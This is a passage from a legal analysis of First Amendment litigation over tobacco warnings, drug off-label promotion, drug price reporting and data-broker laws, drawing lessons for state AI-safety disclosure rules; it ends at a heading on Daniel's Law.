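In June 2009 Congress passed the Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act. At the time, cigarette packs carried one of four Surgeon General's warnings dating from 1984, usually on a side panel. These covered about 5 percent of the pack's surface, according to Smith (2024) in *R J Reynolds Tobacco Company v. Food & Drug Administration*, a later appeals opinion in the dispute. The Act replaced them with nine blunter warnings, such as "Smoking can kill you". The new warnings had to fill the top half of the front and back of every pack and a fifth of every advertisement. The Act also required the FDA to add colour pictures of the health effects of smoking, and it limited most tobacco advertising to black text on a white background.

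The companies sued before the FDA had chosen any pictures. In *Discount Tobacco City & Lottery v. United States* (2012), the Sixth Circuit struck down the black-and-white rule as far broader than necessary but upheld the warnings under Zauderer review. The companies had brought a facial challenge, so they needed to show that no picture could convey the health effects accurately. Judge Jane Stranch listed several that could, including healthy and diseased lungs side by side and a doctor looking at an x-ray. She also found it contradictory for the companies to argue both that the warnings would not reduce smoking and that they would drown out the companies' advertising.

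By then the FDA had published its nine pictures, each with the telephone number 1-800-QUIT-NOW, and five companies had sued over those too. On August 24, 2012, five months after the Sixth Circuit's decision, the D.C. Circuit threw out the pictures by two votes to one in *R.J. Reynolds Tobacco Company v. Food & Drug Administration*. Judge Janice Rogers Brown wrote the opinion. The companies had not challenged the nine written statements, and they told the court they could accept the new text on the side of the pack, or less shocking pictures.

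Brown refused to apply Zauderer review for two reasons. She read that test as limited to rules against deception, and the FDA had not shown that cigarette packs still misled anyone. She also thought the pictures were not purely factual. One showed a man smoking through a hole in his throat. The FDA meant it to symbolize addiction, but a viewer might think such holes were a common result of smoking. The pictures of a crying woman and a man in an "I QUIT" T-shirt gave no health information. In her view, the FDA had chosen these pictures to upset people into quitting.

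That left the Central Hudson test, under which the FDA had to prove that the pictures directly advanced its interest. The agency's lawyers said its interest was in communicating health risks effectively. Brown found this too vague, since they did not explain what the communication was supposed to be effective at. In its published explanation of the rule, the FDA had written about reducing the number of smokers, so she held the agency to that aim and looked for evidence that fewer people would smoke.

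The FDA had little evidence that picture warnings reduce smoking. It had commissioned an online study of 18,000 people, but each person saw a warning only once and then answered questions about feelings, knowledge and intentions. Canada's smoking rate had fallen from 24 percent in the year before it introduced picture warnings to 21 percent in 2002. But Canada had also raised cigarette taxes and restricted smoking in public in the same period, and the FDA conceded that it could not separate the effects.

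The most damaging figure was the FDA's own estimate that its warnings would cut the American smoking rate by about 0.088 percentage points. The agency made the estimate because a presidential order requires agencies to estimate the costs and benefits of major regulations. The FDA compared smoking trends in Canada and the United States, adjusted for cigarette taxes, and credited the remaining difference to Canada's picture warnings. The agency called the method "rudimentary" and acknowledged that the estimate was "in general not statistically distinguishable from zero". Brown replied that the method's shortcuts should, if anything, have overstated the effect. She treated the estimate as close to an admission that the FDA had no evidence.

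The estimate does not show that the warnings would fail, because the data set was too small to rule out either no effect or a useful one. At the time, 0.088 percent of America's roughly 240 million adults was about 210,000 people. But the FDA had the burden of proof, so the uncertainty counted against it. The estimate would hardly have mattered under Zauderer review.

Judge Judith Rogers, dissenting, thought informing smokers was a proper aim in itself and the FDA had ample evidence for it. She would have upheld the pictures and removed only the telephone number. The FDA's *Petition for Rehearing En Banc* (2012) objected that the majority had not discussed five of the nine pictures and had demanded proof that smoking had fallen in other countries. The full court declined to rehear the case. The Justice Department then decided not to seek Supreme Court review, and the FDA said it would design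 new warnings, according to Tobacco Control Laws' *R.J. Reynolds Tobacco Co. v. U.S. Food & Drug Administration* (2012).

The full D.C. Circuit soon rejected half of Brown's reasoning. In a 2014 case about country-of-origin labels on meat, it held that Zauderer review also applies to required disclosures with aims other than preventing deception.

### The FDA's second attempt, 2019 to 2026

The FDA did not propose new warnings until August 2019, after the American Academy of Pediatrics and other health groups had sued it over the delay. It issued the final rule in March 2020. This time it said it wanted the public to better understand the health consequences of smoking, and it expressly disclaimed any aim of reducing smoking. A survey can measure whether public understanding improves.

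The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Georgia's *Philip Morris USA Inc. v. United States Food and Drug Administration* (2025) describes the research. The FDA used 16 focus groups to develop 15 new statements, then ran two large studies:

- The first compared the new statements with the nine that Congress had written. Ten of the 15 did significantly better on two measures: whether people found the information new, and whether they said they had learned something.
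- The second added pictures and compared the results with the existing Surgeon General's warnings. The participants were adolescents, young adults and older adults, and the adult groups included both smokers and nonsmokers. Thirteen combinations beat the old warnings, and the FDA kept 11.

Judging warnings by how much new information they give favours those about less familiar diseases. Instead of "Cigarettes cause cancer", for example, the FDA chose one warning about head and neck cancer and another about bladder cancer, "which can lead to bloody urine". A medical illustrator drew the pictures to show typical symptoms without dramatic additions.

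R.J. Reynolds and other companies sued in Texas within a month. Judge J. Campbell Barker repeatedly postponed the graphic warning rule before deciding the case. Law360's *Big Tobacco Wins 2nd Delay Of Graphic New Warning Labels* (2020) reports an order that moved the start to January 2022. By August 2022, Barker (2022), in *RJ Reynolds Tobacco Co et al v US FDA*, had moved it to October 2023. In December 2022 he ruled for the companies on First Amendment grounds. He reasoned that viewers can interpret a realistic picture in too many ways for it to be purely factual. He also found that the rule failed the Central Hudson test because the government had not tried spending more on its own advertising or tested smaller warnings.

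In March 2024 the Fifth Circuit reversed that decision. Judge Jerry Smith defined factual information as claims that could in principle be proved false, along with fair inferences from them. He reasoned that a fact does not become an opinion because it frightens people, and that a viewer would interpret each picture in light of the words beside it. He considered a statement controversial only if its truth is unsettled or disproven, or if its subject is a live and contentious political dispute, so the companies' dislike of the message was not enough. He also found that the burden was not excessive, because the companies kept more than half the surface of each pack and 80 percent of each advertisement.

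Smith relied partly on a 2022 decision in which the Fifth Circuit had let Texas require social media companies to disclose how they moderate posts. In her post on the tobacco ruling, *5th Circuit allows image-based tobacco warnings in barest nod to consistency on*, the law professor Rebecca Tushnet (2024) wrote that five years earlier she would have thought the result unlikely. She attributed it to a sudden shift in the politics of commercial speech. Conservative judges had become more willing to uphold compelled disclosures once Republican states began to impose them on technology companies. R.J. Reynolds argued in its *Petition for Writ of Certiorari* (2024) that the Fifth Circuit now disagreed with the D.C. and Ninth Circuits, but the Supreme Court declined to take the case.

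The FDA had won on the First Amendment, but the warnings still did not appear. The companies had also claimed that the FDA broke the 2009 Act and the federal law on how agencies make rules, and Barker had not yet ruled on those claims. In January 2025 he postponed the rule again. Willett (2026), in *R J Reynolds Tobacco Company v. Food & Drug Administration*, affirmed that order for the Fifth Circuit on August 18, 2026. Congress had required each pack to carry "one of the following labels" and listed nine, but the FDA required 11. The agency may "adjust" the text, but Willett concluded that this power probably does not let it add warnings.

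A second group of companies, led by Philip Morris, had meanwhile won in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Georgia for a different reason. The judge rejected the argument about nine and 11 labels but threw out the rule in August 2025 because the FDA had not released the raw data from its studies for public comment. The FDA had compared its warnings with the average of the four old ones. The companies obtained the data during the lawsuit, reanalysed it and found that one of the old warnings, "Cigarette Smoke Contains Carbon Monoxide", scored significantly higher for new information than four of the FDA's replacements. The court held only that the companies should have had the chance to make this argument before the FDA decided, and did not hold that the new warnings were ineffective.

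The FDA appealed on October 27, 2025 (Tobacco Law Blog, *FDA Takes Cigarette Graphic Health Warnings Fight to Eleventh Circuit*, 2025), and Philip Morris filed its brief in April 2026 (Caulder, *Philip Morris Urges 11th Circ. To Affirm FDA Rule Toss*, 2026). The August 2026 ruling left the rule postponed in Texas and void under the Georgia judgment, with the Texas case still awaiting a final decision (FBT Gibbons, *FDA's Graphic Warnings Rule for Cigarette Packaging Remains on Hold After Fifth*, 2026). The 2024 First Amendment ruling stands, and American cigarette packs still carry the warning text from 1984.

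### The corrective statements, 2006 to 2017

Another case tested what a court can make companies admit after finding that they lied. The Justice Department sued the major cigarette makers in 1999 under the federal racketeering law. In August 2006, after a nine-month trial, Judge Gladys Kessler found in *United States v. Philip Morris* that they had deceived the public for decades about the dangers of smoking. She ordered them to publish corrective statements on five subjects: the health effects of smoking, secondhand smoke, addiction, "light" cigarettes, and the manipulation of nicotine.

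An appeals court upheld most of the order in 2009. The companies then argued that the new tobacco Act had made the order unnecessary, but they lost in 2012. That November, Kessler settled the wording of the statements. Each would begin with a federal court's finding that the companies "deliberately deceived the American public", followed by the words "Here is the truth" and then the facts.

The companies appealed again, and in 2015 they won their challenge to the introduction. The racketeering law allows a judge to prevent future violations, and the appeals court decided that an admission of past deceit would not do that. The court left the health facts almost unchanged. After another appeal in 2017 over the revised introductions, the statements appeared in newspapers and on television that November, more than 11 years after the original order. The published introduction no longer included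 "Here is the truth" and said only that a court had ordered the companies to make the statement. The statements still included the fact that smoking kills an average of 1,200 Americans every day.

Signs in shops took longer still, partly because the 2009 decision required Kessler to consider the rights of shopkeepers who had done nothing wrong. KFF Health News' *Judge Blocks Graphic Warnings On Cigarettes; Store Signs Get New Rules* reported the sign requirement in December 2022, the same week Barker blocked the graphic warnings.

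A corrective order has a stronger legal basis than an ordinary warning because it corrects specific false claims. The D.C. Circuit drew that distinction in 2012, citing an earlier order that made Listerine's manufacturer admit that the mouthwash did not prevent colds. A state that proved an AI developer had lied about its safety testing could use the same reasoning to demand a correction, but not to justify a general warning on every developer's products.

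### What carries over to AI rules

The companies caused only part of the delay over graphic warnings. Seven years passed between the 2012 ruling and the FDA's next proposal, and for most of that time no court order was stopping the agency. But the companies' First Amendment claim, which they eventually lost, kept the second rule from taking effect as planned in 2021. Because Barker had decided only that claim, the companies could still pursue their other claims when it failed, and those have kept the rule blocked since. An AI company can likewise follow a failed speech claim with claims about trade secrets or vague wording, unless the judge decides them all together.

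State AI laws are less vulnerable to some of those later claims. A legislature that writes a duty into a statute does not have to publish its data for comment, and challengers cannot claim that it exceeded authority delegated by statute. An agency that adds duties by regulation, as New York's new AI office may do, is more like the FDA. Such an agency would be wise to release its evidence early and stay close to the words of the statute.

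The tobacco cases also show how a regulator's stated purpose can hurt it later. The FDA lost in 2012 because it had said its warnings would reduce smoking and could not prove it. In 2020 it claimed only that they would improve understanding, which helped it win in 2024. Two years later Willett used that modest aim against the agency. He reasoned that temporarily delaying a rule that was not meant to change behaviour would do the public little harm, whereas without a delay the companies would spend money on new packaging that they could never recover from the government. A state defending an AI disclosure rule could face the same problem. If it says the rule will prevent disasters, the company will ask for proof, but if it says the rule merely informs people, a judge may see no urgency.

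Judges were more willing to uphold plain factual text than wording or pictures they thought were meant to shame the company or upset the customer. They allowed the health facts in the corrective statements but rejected the accusation above them. The 2024 decision complicates this pattern because it upheld pictures of diseased bodies, but those pictures illustrated specific medical claims that nobody seriously disputed. States that now require warning labels on social media have a harder time defending them, because researchers still disagree about how much harm the products cause.

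Many AI warnings would be even harder to defend. "Cigarettes cause cancer" summarises decades of research on people who smoked. A statement that a model could help someone build a biological weapon is partly a forecast, and experts disagree about such forecasts. Under Smith's approach, that disagreement could make the statement controversial, even though he is among the judges most favourable to compelled warnings. A developer's report that its model passed or failed a particular test is much more like the tobacco warnings, because anyone with access to the model can check it.

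The Central Hudson test would be especially difficult for a state that relied on forecasts. The FDA could not show a statistically clear effect on smoking, even though tens of millions of Americans smoked every day and governments had measured smoking for decades. No state can show a fall in AI catastrophes when none has happened. A state would have to prove a more immediate effect, such as that officials or customers learn facts from the disclosure that they would not otherwise have known. Testing and approval rules raise different questions, which e-cigarette makers litigated in *Nicopure v. FDA*.

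## What the drug-industry cases show about marketing bans and price reporting

Cigarette makers mostly fought over messages that the government wanted them to print, while drug makers have more often sued for the right to make true statements that the government wanted to suppress. Drug makers also already have to prove to a regulator that a product is safe before selling it, a requirement that some people want for AI companies.

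### Why the FDA restricts sales talk

The FDA approves a drug for specific uses, after the manufacturer has shown in clinical trials that it is safe and effective for each of them. Doctors may then legally prescribe it for any purpose they think appropriate. This off-label prescribing is common. In *United States v. Caronia*, Judge Denny Chin cites a 2003 study of 160 common drugs in which off-label use accounted for about 21 percent of prescriptions. Off-label promotion, in which the manufacturer markets an approved drug for an unapproved use, has often led to prosecution. In July 2012, GlaxoSmithKline agreed to pay $3 billion to settle charges that included off-label promotion.

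A ban on off-label promotion is a speech rule, because a professor of medicine may say things about a drug that its manufacturer may not. But the ban also supports the testing system. If a company could get a drug approved for a rare disease and then advertise it for back pain, it would have little reason to pay for a back pain trial, especially one that might fail.

Federal law forbids selling a "misbranded" drug but does not expressly forbid off-label promotion. A drug is misbranded if, among other things, its label lacks adequate directions for its intended use, and officials can infer that use from what the company tells customers. The FDA reasons that no label can give adequate directions for a use the agency never approved, so promoting a lawful drug for such a use can make it misbranded.

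### Why courts preferred disclaimers to bans

The Washington Legal Foundation won the first big case, *Washington Legal Foundation v. Friedman* (1998). FDA guidance had limited how manufacturers could distribute journal articles and textbooks about off-label uses, and how much they could influence educational seminars for doctors. The agency argued that it was regulating conduct, and that scientific claims were presumptively misleading until it had evaluated them. Judge Royce Lamberth rejected both arguments, writing that the FDA "exaggerates its overall place in the universe". He accepted that the limits encouraged companies to seek approval for new uses, but found that they failed the Central Hudson test because the FDA could have let companies distribute the articles with a notice that it had not approved the use. An appeals court vacated much of his order in 2000 without deciding the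 constitutional question, after the FDA said that the guidance did not itself prohibit anything.

*Pearson v. Shalala* (1999) concerned dietary supplements. The FDA allowed a health claim on a label only if "significant scientific agreement" supported it. Two sellers, Durk Pearson and Sandy Shaw, wanted to print four claims, including one that omega-3 fatty acids may reduce the risk of heart disease. The D.C. Circuit held that the FDA could not reject such claims without considering whether a disclaimer, such as a statement that the evidence was inconclusive, would stop them from misleading buyers. The agency could still ban a claim if the evidence against it outweighed the evidence for it, or if disclaimers would not work. The court also noted that nobody thought these supplements were dangerous, and suggested that drugs might be different.

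In *Thompson v. Western States Medical Center* (2002), the Supreme Court considered pharmacies that mix, or "compound", drugs for individual patients. Nobody could run a clinical trial for every mixture, so a 1997 law exempted these pharmacies from the approval process if they did not advertise particular compounded drugs. Congress assumed that a pharmacy that advertised was probably operating as an unlicensed drug manufacturer. The Court struck down the advertising ban by five votes to four. It agreed that protecting the approval system was a substantial interest and assumed that the ban helped, but it said Congress could have regulated large-scale manufacturing directly, for example by limiting quantities or forbidding commercial-scale equipment. Justice Stephen Breyer argued in dissent that advertising would create demand for untested drugs among patients who did not need them.

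In 2012 contaminated injections from a Massachusetts compounding pharmacy killed more than 60 people. The next year Congress removed the advertising ban from the statute and created a category of large compounders that register with the FDA and accept inspections. This was close to what the majority had suggested eleven years earlier.

### Caronia and Amarin

Alfred Caronia sold Xyrem, a powerful sedative that the FDA had approved for some patients with narcolepsy. Its active ingredient, GHB, is notorious as a date-rape drug. In October 2005 a doctor working with federal investigators recorded Caronia agreeing that Xyrem could treat muscle disorders, chronic pain and fatigue. A jury convicted him of conspiring to sell a misbranded drug, and the judge sentenced him to a year's probation.

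In December 2012 the Second Circuit threw out the conviction by two votes to one. The government argued that it had used the sales talk only as evidence of the drug's intended use. Chin was willing to assume that this would be lawful, but he concluded from the record that the prosecutors had not done it and that the jury had convicted Caronia for his words. The prosecutors had mentioned promotion more than 40 times in closing arguments, and the trial judge had told the jury that sales representatives may not promote off-label uses.

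Chin relied on *Sorrell v. IMS Health*, a 2011 Supreme Court decision about pharmacy data, to find that the ban singled out both a message and a kind of speaker. He also found that it failed the Central Hudson test. Doctors could still prescribe Xyrem off-label and discuss it with each other, so silencing the manufacturer did little to protect patients and might deprive doctors of useful information. The government could instead require disclaimers, cap off-label prescriptions or prohibit the most dangerous uses. Judge Debra Ann Livingston dissented, warning that the reasoning threatened the foundations of drug regulation because a company free to promote a drug for any use would have little incentive to test it for that use.

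The decision covered less than many drug makers hoped. Bexis (2012), writing on a blog for lawyers who defend drug companies, pointed out that the court reversed one man's conviction but did not order the FDA to do anything. Justia's *United States v. Caronia* (2012) notes that the holding applies only to approved drugs whose off-label use is lawful, so it does not help a company selling an unapproved drug.

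*Amarin v. FDA* (2015) allowed a company to claim protection in advance under Chin's reasoning. Amarin made Vascepa, a purified fish-oil capsule approved for people with very high levels of triglycerides, a fat in the blood. A trial that Amarin designed with the FDA showed that the drug also lowered triglycerides in people with moderately high levels. The FDA still refused to approve that use, because other research had made it doubt that lowering triglycerides prevented heart attacks. Amarin wanted to give doctors the trial results and quote a cautious statement about omega-3 and heart disease that supplement makers could already print on their bottles because of *Pearson*.

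Judge Paul Engelmayer, a federal trial judge in New York, granted a preliminary injunction. He held that the government could not treat truthful, non-misleading promotion as the illegal act in a misbranding case. He went through Amarin's proposed statements and disclaimers one by one and changed some of the wording. He also warned that a fair statement can become misleading as new studies appear. The parties settled in 2016, and the FDA agreed to let Amarin submit up to two proposed communications a year for advance review.

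Livingston's fear about testing did not come true here. Amarin completed a trial of more than 8,000 patients, which found in 2018 that Vascepa reduced serious heart problems by about a quarter, and the FDA approved the drug for that purpose in 2019. But the trial had begun years before the ruling, so it is weak evidence of what companies do once they can promote a drug without approval.

### The government's answer in Facteau

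Acclarent sold the Stratus, a device that doctors place in the sinuses. The FDA had cleared it for use with saline, but prosecutors said the company meant it to deliver a steroid. A jury acquitted two former executives, William Facteau and Patrick Fabian, of the felony charges. According to the Washington Legal Foundation's *United States v. Facteau* (2023), the jury also found that they had made no false or misleading statements. It still convicted them of misdemeanors for distributing a device without the required clearance, and the trial judge fined Facteau $1 million and Fabian $500,000.

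In December 2023 the First Circuit affirmed the convictions. Judge Kermit Lipez held that prosecutors may use promotional speech as evidence of a product's intended use without raising a First Amendment problem. The crime was distributing the device for a use the FDA had not cleared, and the promotional speech helped prove that use. The Food and Drug Law Institute's *U.S. v. Facteau* describes the jury's verdict as the government's first success against a free-speech defense in an off-label case, after more than fifteen years of losses.

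McConnell, a former federal prosecutor, thinks the opinion contradicts itself. The court acknowledged that truthful off-label promotion is protected, but admitted it as evidence of intent on charges that did not require criminal intent. The contradiction is smaller than he suggests, because an intended use is different from an intent to deceive. A company can honestly promote a product for a use it has no permission to sell it for. Still, the same truthful sales pitch may be protected in New York and help convict an executive in Boston. The Supreme Court has never decided an off-label promotion case.

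The FDA still maintains that it can act against off-label promotion, but it has loosened its restrictions. Under a 2021 rule, a manufacturer's knowledge that doctors prescribe its product off-label does not by itself establish a new intended use. Under final guidance from January 2025, companies may send doctors scientifically sound studies of unapproved uses if they disclose the studies' limitations and the lack of approval. Lamberth had proposed much the same arrangement in 1998. The agency says it does not intend to treat such material, on its own, as evidence of a new intended use. The guidance covers communications with health professionals, so it does not permit television advertisements for unapproved uses.

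### Price reports in Oregon

Drug companies have had less success challenging laws that require them to disclose information. In 2018 Oregon required manufacturers to report to a state agency on any drug that cost at least $100 a month and whose price had risen at least 10 percent in a year. The reports must include costs, revenue, profit and "the factors that contributed to the price increase". The agency publishes them but withholds trade secrets unless the public interest requires disclosure. The industry's trade association, PhRMA, sued, and a trial judge declared the whole reporting requirement unconstitutional.

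The Ninth Circuit reversed him in August 2025. Judge Lucy Koh (2025), in *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi*, distinguished a report to an agency from a message that a company must deliver to customers. PhRMA argued that strict scrutiny applies to every compelled report unless the content is commercial speech. Koh preferred Oregon's view that strict scrutiny is the starting point only when a report demands a political or ideological statement. She pointed out that under PhRMA's approach, even the tax form on which charities describe their work would probably face strict scrutiny. But she did not adopt Oregon's view as law, because the state won under either view.

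Koh classified the reports as commercial speech, since they gave economic facts about specific products on the market, and upheld the law under the Central Hudson test. The trial judge had faulted Oregon for having no data that the law would reduce prices. Koh answered that Oregon had promised only to give buyers better information for negotiating, and that common sense was enough to show that publishing price information would do that. She also noted that the state published the reports itself, which left companies free to give their own account. Earlier Ninth Circuit decisions had blocked laws that made internet companies give opinions on hate speech or harm to children, but she considered a company's reasons for a past price increase to be historical facts.

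Judge Carlos Bea dissented in part. He accepted the duty to report items such as list prices and sales revenue, but thought that explaining pricing strategy went beyond commercial speech. Oregon's lawyer had told the court that the state would accept "supply cost increases, research costs, and investor return" as a complete list of factors. That concession made the burden look trivial, but it is hard to see how such an answer would help anyone negotiate.

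PhRMA has asked the Supreme Court to take the case, now called *PhRMA v. O'Day*. xAI's *Brief for Amicus Curiae X.AI LLC in Support of Petitioner* (2026) supports PhRMA because the trial judge in xAI's California case relied on Koh's definition of commercial speech. The company argues that her reasoning has no limit, since customers would also like to know how Rolex sets its prices or how many hours junior bankers at Goldman Sachs work. It adds that a court would surely apply strict scrutiny if Oregon banned drug makers from explaining their prices, so a law forcing them to explain should face the same test.

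The problem with the second argument is that courts protect commercial speech mainly for its value to buyers, and a disclosure rule gives buyers information while a ban takes it away. The complaint about limits is harder to answer. Koh said that mere consumer curiosity is not enough, and she stressed how little buyers know about drug prices. But a state could describe almost any disclosure as closing a gap in what buyers know. Oregon's *Brief in Opposition* (2026) calls the ruling an application of settled law to particular facts. The justices have asked for the federal government's view, which suggests that at least some of them want to look more closely.

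### Medicare price negotiation

In 2022 Congress required Medicare, the federal health insurance program for older people, to negotiate the prices of some of its most expensive drugs. A manufacturer that refuses must pay a steep tax or withdraw all its products from Medicare and Medicaid. Several companies objected that the process forced them to sign agreements calling the result a "maximum fair price", although they considered it neither negotiated nor fair. The Daily Record (2026) summarises their First Amendment claim as an objection to conveying the government's views.

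In *From Constitutional Attack to Statutory Combat*, Bullock counts at least eighteen decisions against the manufacturers on this and other constitutional claims. The Second and Third Circuits reasoned that companies have no right to sell to the government at prices they choose, and that they can leave the program. The Department of Justice made the same point against the compelled-speech claim in its *Brief for the Respondents in Opposition* (2026). On May 18, 2026, the Supreme Court declined to hear six companies' appeals, which leaves those rulings in place without endorsing them. The first negotiated prices took effect in January 2026, and manufacturers now mostly argue that Medicare misread the statute when it chose particular drugs.

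The courts in these cases relied heavily on the drug companies' ability to opt out. A government agency that buys AI models could use the same reasoning to demand safety reports from its suppliers, but the reasoning would not support a state that imposes the duty on every developer.

### How far this carries over to claims about model safety

The courts that protected drug makers' speech did not disturb their duty to prove a drug safe before selling it. In *Western States*, the court treated protecting the approval system as a substantial interest, and in *Caronia*, the court suggested stricter rules on conduct as an alternative to censorship. This implies that a state has a better chance of defending a law that requires AI companies to test their models than one that bans truthful statements about the results.

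Suppose a state forbids developers to advertise a model as resistant to misuse until an agency has verified the claim. The state would be taking the same position that the FDA lost in *Friedman* and *Pearson*. A developer with real test results would argue that the state could instead require it to describe the tests and disclose that nobody outside the company had checked them. The three frontier laws avoid this problem because they forbid only false or misleading safety statements.

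Under *Facteau*, states could also use a developer's truthful advertising as evidence against it. If a law required extra testing for models intended to give medical advice, the developer's advertisements could help prove that its model fell under the law. The state would then penalize the developer for skipping the tests.

The comparison is weaker in other respects. Vascepa's maker had a controlled trial to support a narrow claim about a measurable substance in the blood. A claim that a model "cannot help build a weapon" depends on which prompts the testers tried, and a user may defeat the safeguards a week later. Engelmayer's warning about statements that go out of date therefore applies more strongly to AI. A court could more easily find a broad safety claim misleading, but a state would have more trouble proving a carefully worded one false, because developers and regulators have not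 agreed on an equivalent of a clinical trial.

Drug makers also spoke to doctors, who could judge the evidence, about products that had already passed safety tests for at least one use. Most AI customers lack that expertise, and none of the three frontier laws requires approval before release. Both differences give a state a stronger reason to worry about exaggerated claims. But without an approval process to protect, the state cannot use the FDA's best argument for restricting true claims. Developers also argue that models are speech, which no one has seriously argued about pills, so the drug cases cannot by themselves establish that pre-market review of model releases is constitutional.

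## What the data-broker cases show about rules on information itself

Drug makers argue about what they may say to sell a product, whereas data brokers sell information itself. Brokers collect facts about people from public records, shops, apps and other companies, combine them into lists or profiles, and sell these to advertisers, landlords, political campaigns and other buyers. Credit bureaus and websites that let people look up a stranger's address are in the same business.

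Brokers argue that a limit on selling data is a limit on speech, because a seller who hands over a list of facts is telling the buyer something. Newspapers also sell facts without losing their constitutional protection. A limit on using data burdens speech less obviously, but a company may want the data to decide what to say and to whom. States reply that a file of addresses sent between two computers is merchandise, and that the people listed never agreed to the sale. AI developers have a large stake in this argument because a rule on what they may collect also limits what a model can learn.

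### Prescription records and the First Circuit

When a pharmacy fills a prescription, it records the doctor's name, the drug and the dose. Companies such as IMS Health bought these records without patients' names and worked out what each doctor prescribed. They sold the results mainly to drug makers, which send sales representatives called detailers to doctors' offices. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Sorrell v. IMS Health, Inc.*, drug makers use these visits only for expensive brand-name drugs because the visits cost so much. Maine, New Hampshire and Vermont restricted the sale of the records for marketing to protect doctors' privacy. They also hoped that if sales visits became less effective, doctors would prescribe more cheap generic drugs.

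New Hampshire's law reached an appeals court first, in *IMS Health v. Ayotte* (2008). The First Circuit held that the law regulated conduct and so fell outside the First Amendment. It reasoned that prescription records had become a commodity, and that the data companies had no more protection in selling them than they would in selling beef jerky. The court also compared the law to antitrust rules, under which the government may forbid a price-fixing agreement because of its effect on trade, even though the agreement consists of words.

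The judges added that the law would pass the Central Hudson test even if it did regulate speech, because weaker sales pitches would reduce spending on drugs. In 2010 the same court upheld Maine's law, which protected only doctors who asked for confidentiality.

### Sorrell v. IMS Health

Vermont's law, as described in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Sorrell v. IMS Health Inc.* (2011), barred pharmacies and insurers from selling records that identified doctors, or letting anyone use those records for marketing, unless the doctor consented. Drug makers also needed the doctor's consent to use the records for marketing. The state and the companies disagreed about whether the ban on sales covered every sale or only sales for marketing.

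Vermont still allowed others to use the records for medical research, insurance reimbursement and managing patients' care. It also allowed their use in what the First Amendment Encyclopedia describes as the state's own drug-education program, which told doctors about cheaper treatments. Some states went further and sent "counterdetailers" to talk doctors out of prescribing brand-name drugs. The Supreme Court noted that some counterdetailers used the same kind of records, sometimes supplied by the state, to choose which doctors to visit.

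The Court struck down Vermont's law 6–3. Justice Anthony Kennedy saw a strong argument that the records themselves were speech: "Facts, after all, are the beginning point for much of the speech" that advances knowledge. But he did not need to decide whether they were. Even if the records were only a commodity, Vermont had withheld them from particular speakers because of what those speakers would say. He compared this to a law forbidding trade magazines to buy ink, which would burden speech even though ink is not speech.

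The law was content-based because it singled out marketing, and speaker-based because it singled out drug makers. Vermont's legislature had also written in its findings that the "marketplace for ideas on medicine safety and effectiveness is frequently one-sided", and Kennedy treated such statements as evidence that the state wanted to weaken a viewpoint it disliked. Corn-Revere (2011), in *Supreme Court Invalidates Vermont Law Limiting Data Mining for Pharmaceutical “Detailing”*, took the decision's main principle to be that government cannot restrict commercial speech for being too persuasive.

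The Court then rejected Vermont's justifications, which it said would fail under either the Central Hudson test or a stricter one. The privacy argument was weak because the state let almost anyone except marketers have the records, so a doctor who refused consent kept them only from drug makers. Doctors who felt harassed by sales visits could decline them. Lower drug spending was a proper goal, but the state could not pursue it by keeping truthful, persuasive speech from doctors who were able to judge it.

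Kennedy suggested that Vermont would have had a stronger case if it had banned nearly all sales and disclosures. His example was the federal health-privacy rule, which allows disclosure "in only a few narrow and well-justified circumstances" (quoted in a summary by the law firm Alston & Bird). A state may therefore be safer restricting more speech. Though odd for a free-speech doctrine, this follows from the Court's concern with favouritism, because a state that restricts everyone gives no side an advantage.

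Justice Stephen Breyer, joined by Justices Ruth Bader Ginsburg and Elena Kagan, would have upheld the law as ordinary economic regulation. Pharmacies had the records because governments required them to keep such records, and the Court had never stopped a government from restricting the use of information gathered under such a requirement. He gave examples of similar rules. A car dealer who checks a customer's credit may not use credit files to look for new customers, and a regulator might let gas companies share customers' usage data with energy researchers but not with firms selling stoves. Breyer warned that the majority had opened "a Pandora's Box" of challenges to rules like these.

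Readers still disagree about how much the Court decided in *Sorrell*. Ashutosh Bhagwat's *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2012), an article, finds broad hints in the opinion that disclosing personal data is fully protected speech, and calls the implications for privacy law "dramatic" and "extremely troubling". EPIC's *Atlas Data Privacy Corp. v. We Inform LLC* (2025), a brief from a privacy group, argues that the Court objected only to restrictions that discriminate by viewpoint. Kennedy's opinion supports a reading between these two, because it left open whether data is speech but relied on discrimination by content and speaker as well as viewpoint.

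### Telephone records, credit files and faces

Companies had won an important data case before *Sorrell*. In 1998 the Federal Communications Commission required telephone companies to get customers' permission before using their calling records to market new kinds of service. In *U.S. West v. FCC* (1999), the Tenth Circuit threw out the rule 2–1. Applying the Central Hudson test, the majority found that the commission had speculated about harm to privacy without documenting it, and had not shown why letting customers opt out would be inadequate. The D.C. Circuit upheld a later permission rule in 2009, after the commission had gathered more evidence about what happens when phone companies share records with business partners. *U.S. West* still matters for AI because the Tenth Circuit covers Colorado, one of the states that xAI has sued.

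The credit bureau Trans Union fared worse. It used its files on about 190 million adults to compile marketing lists, such as lists of people with a car loan or a department-store card. The Federal Trade Commission ordered it to stop because a 1970 law limits the use of credit reports. In *Trans Union v. FTC* (2001), the D.C. Circuit agreed that the lists were speech but gave them reduced protection, since they concerned private matters and interested only the company and its customers. The court also rejected the company's argument that Congress had unfairly singled out credit bureaus, because no one else had such detailed and constantly updated financial records on so many people. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case, with Justice Kennedy dissenting.

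*Trans Union* is hard to reconcile fully with *Sorrell*, because the credit law also forbids marketing while allowing other uses. But the credit law starts from a general ban and lists permitted purposes, whereas Vermont's law left most uses open. Congress also was not promoting a competing sales message.

Clearview AI made the argument in a form closer to current AI disputes. The company copied more than three billion photographs from the internet, computed a "faceprint" from each face, and sold a service that identifies a stranger from a snapshot. A 2008 Illinois law requires companies to get a person's consent before collecting their biometric data. Clearview argued that the photographs were public and that the First Amendment protected its right to collect and analyse them, much as a search engine does.

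Two trial judges in Illinois rejected that defense, one in state court in 2021 and one in federal court in 2022. They accepted that making faceprints had something to do with speech, but they applied the O'Brien test, which covers rules whose purpose is unrelated to any message. Illinois regulated the extraction of a measurement that a person cannot change, regardless of what Clearview meant to say with it. Making a photograph public does not make the faceprint taken from it public. Clearview also objected that it could not ask billions of strangers for consent, but the state judge thought the company had created that problem itself.

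Clearview lost its constitutional argument in both cases on motions to dismiss, then settled before trial, so no appeals court reviewed the reasoning. Under the state settlement, Clearview agreed to stop giving most private companies access to its database nationwide.

### Daniel's Law

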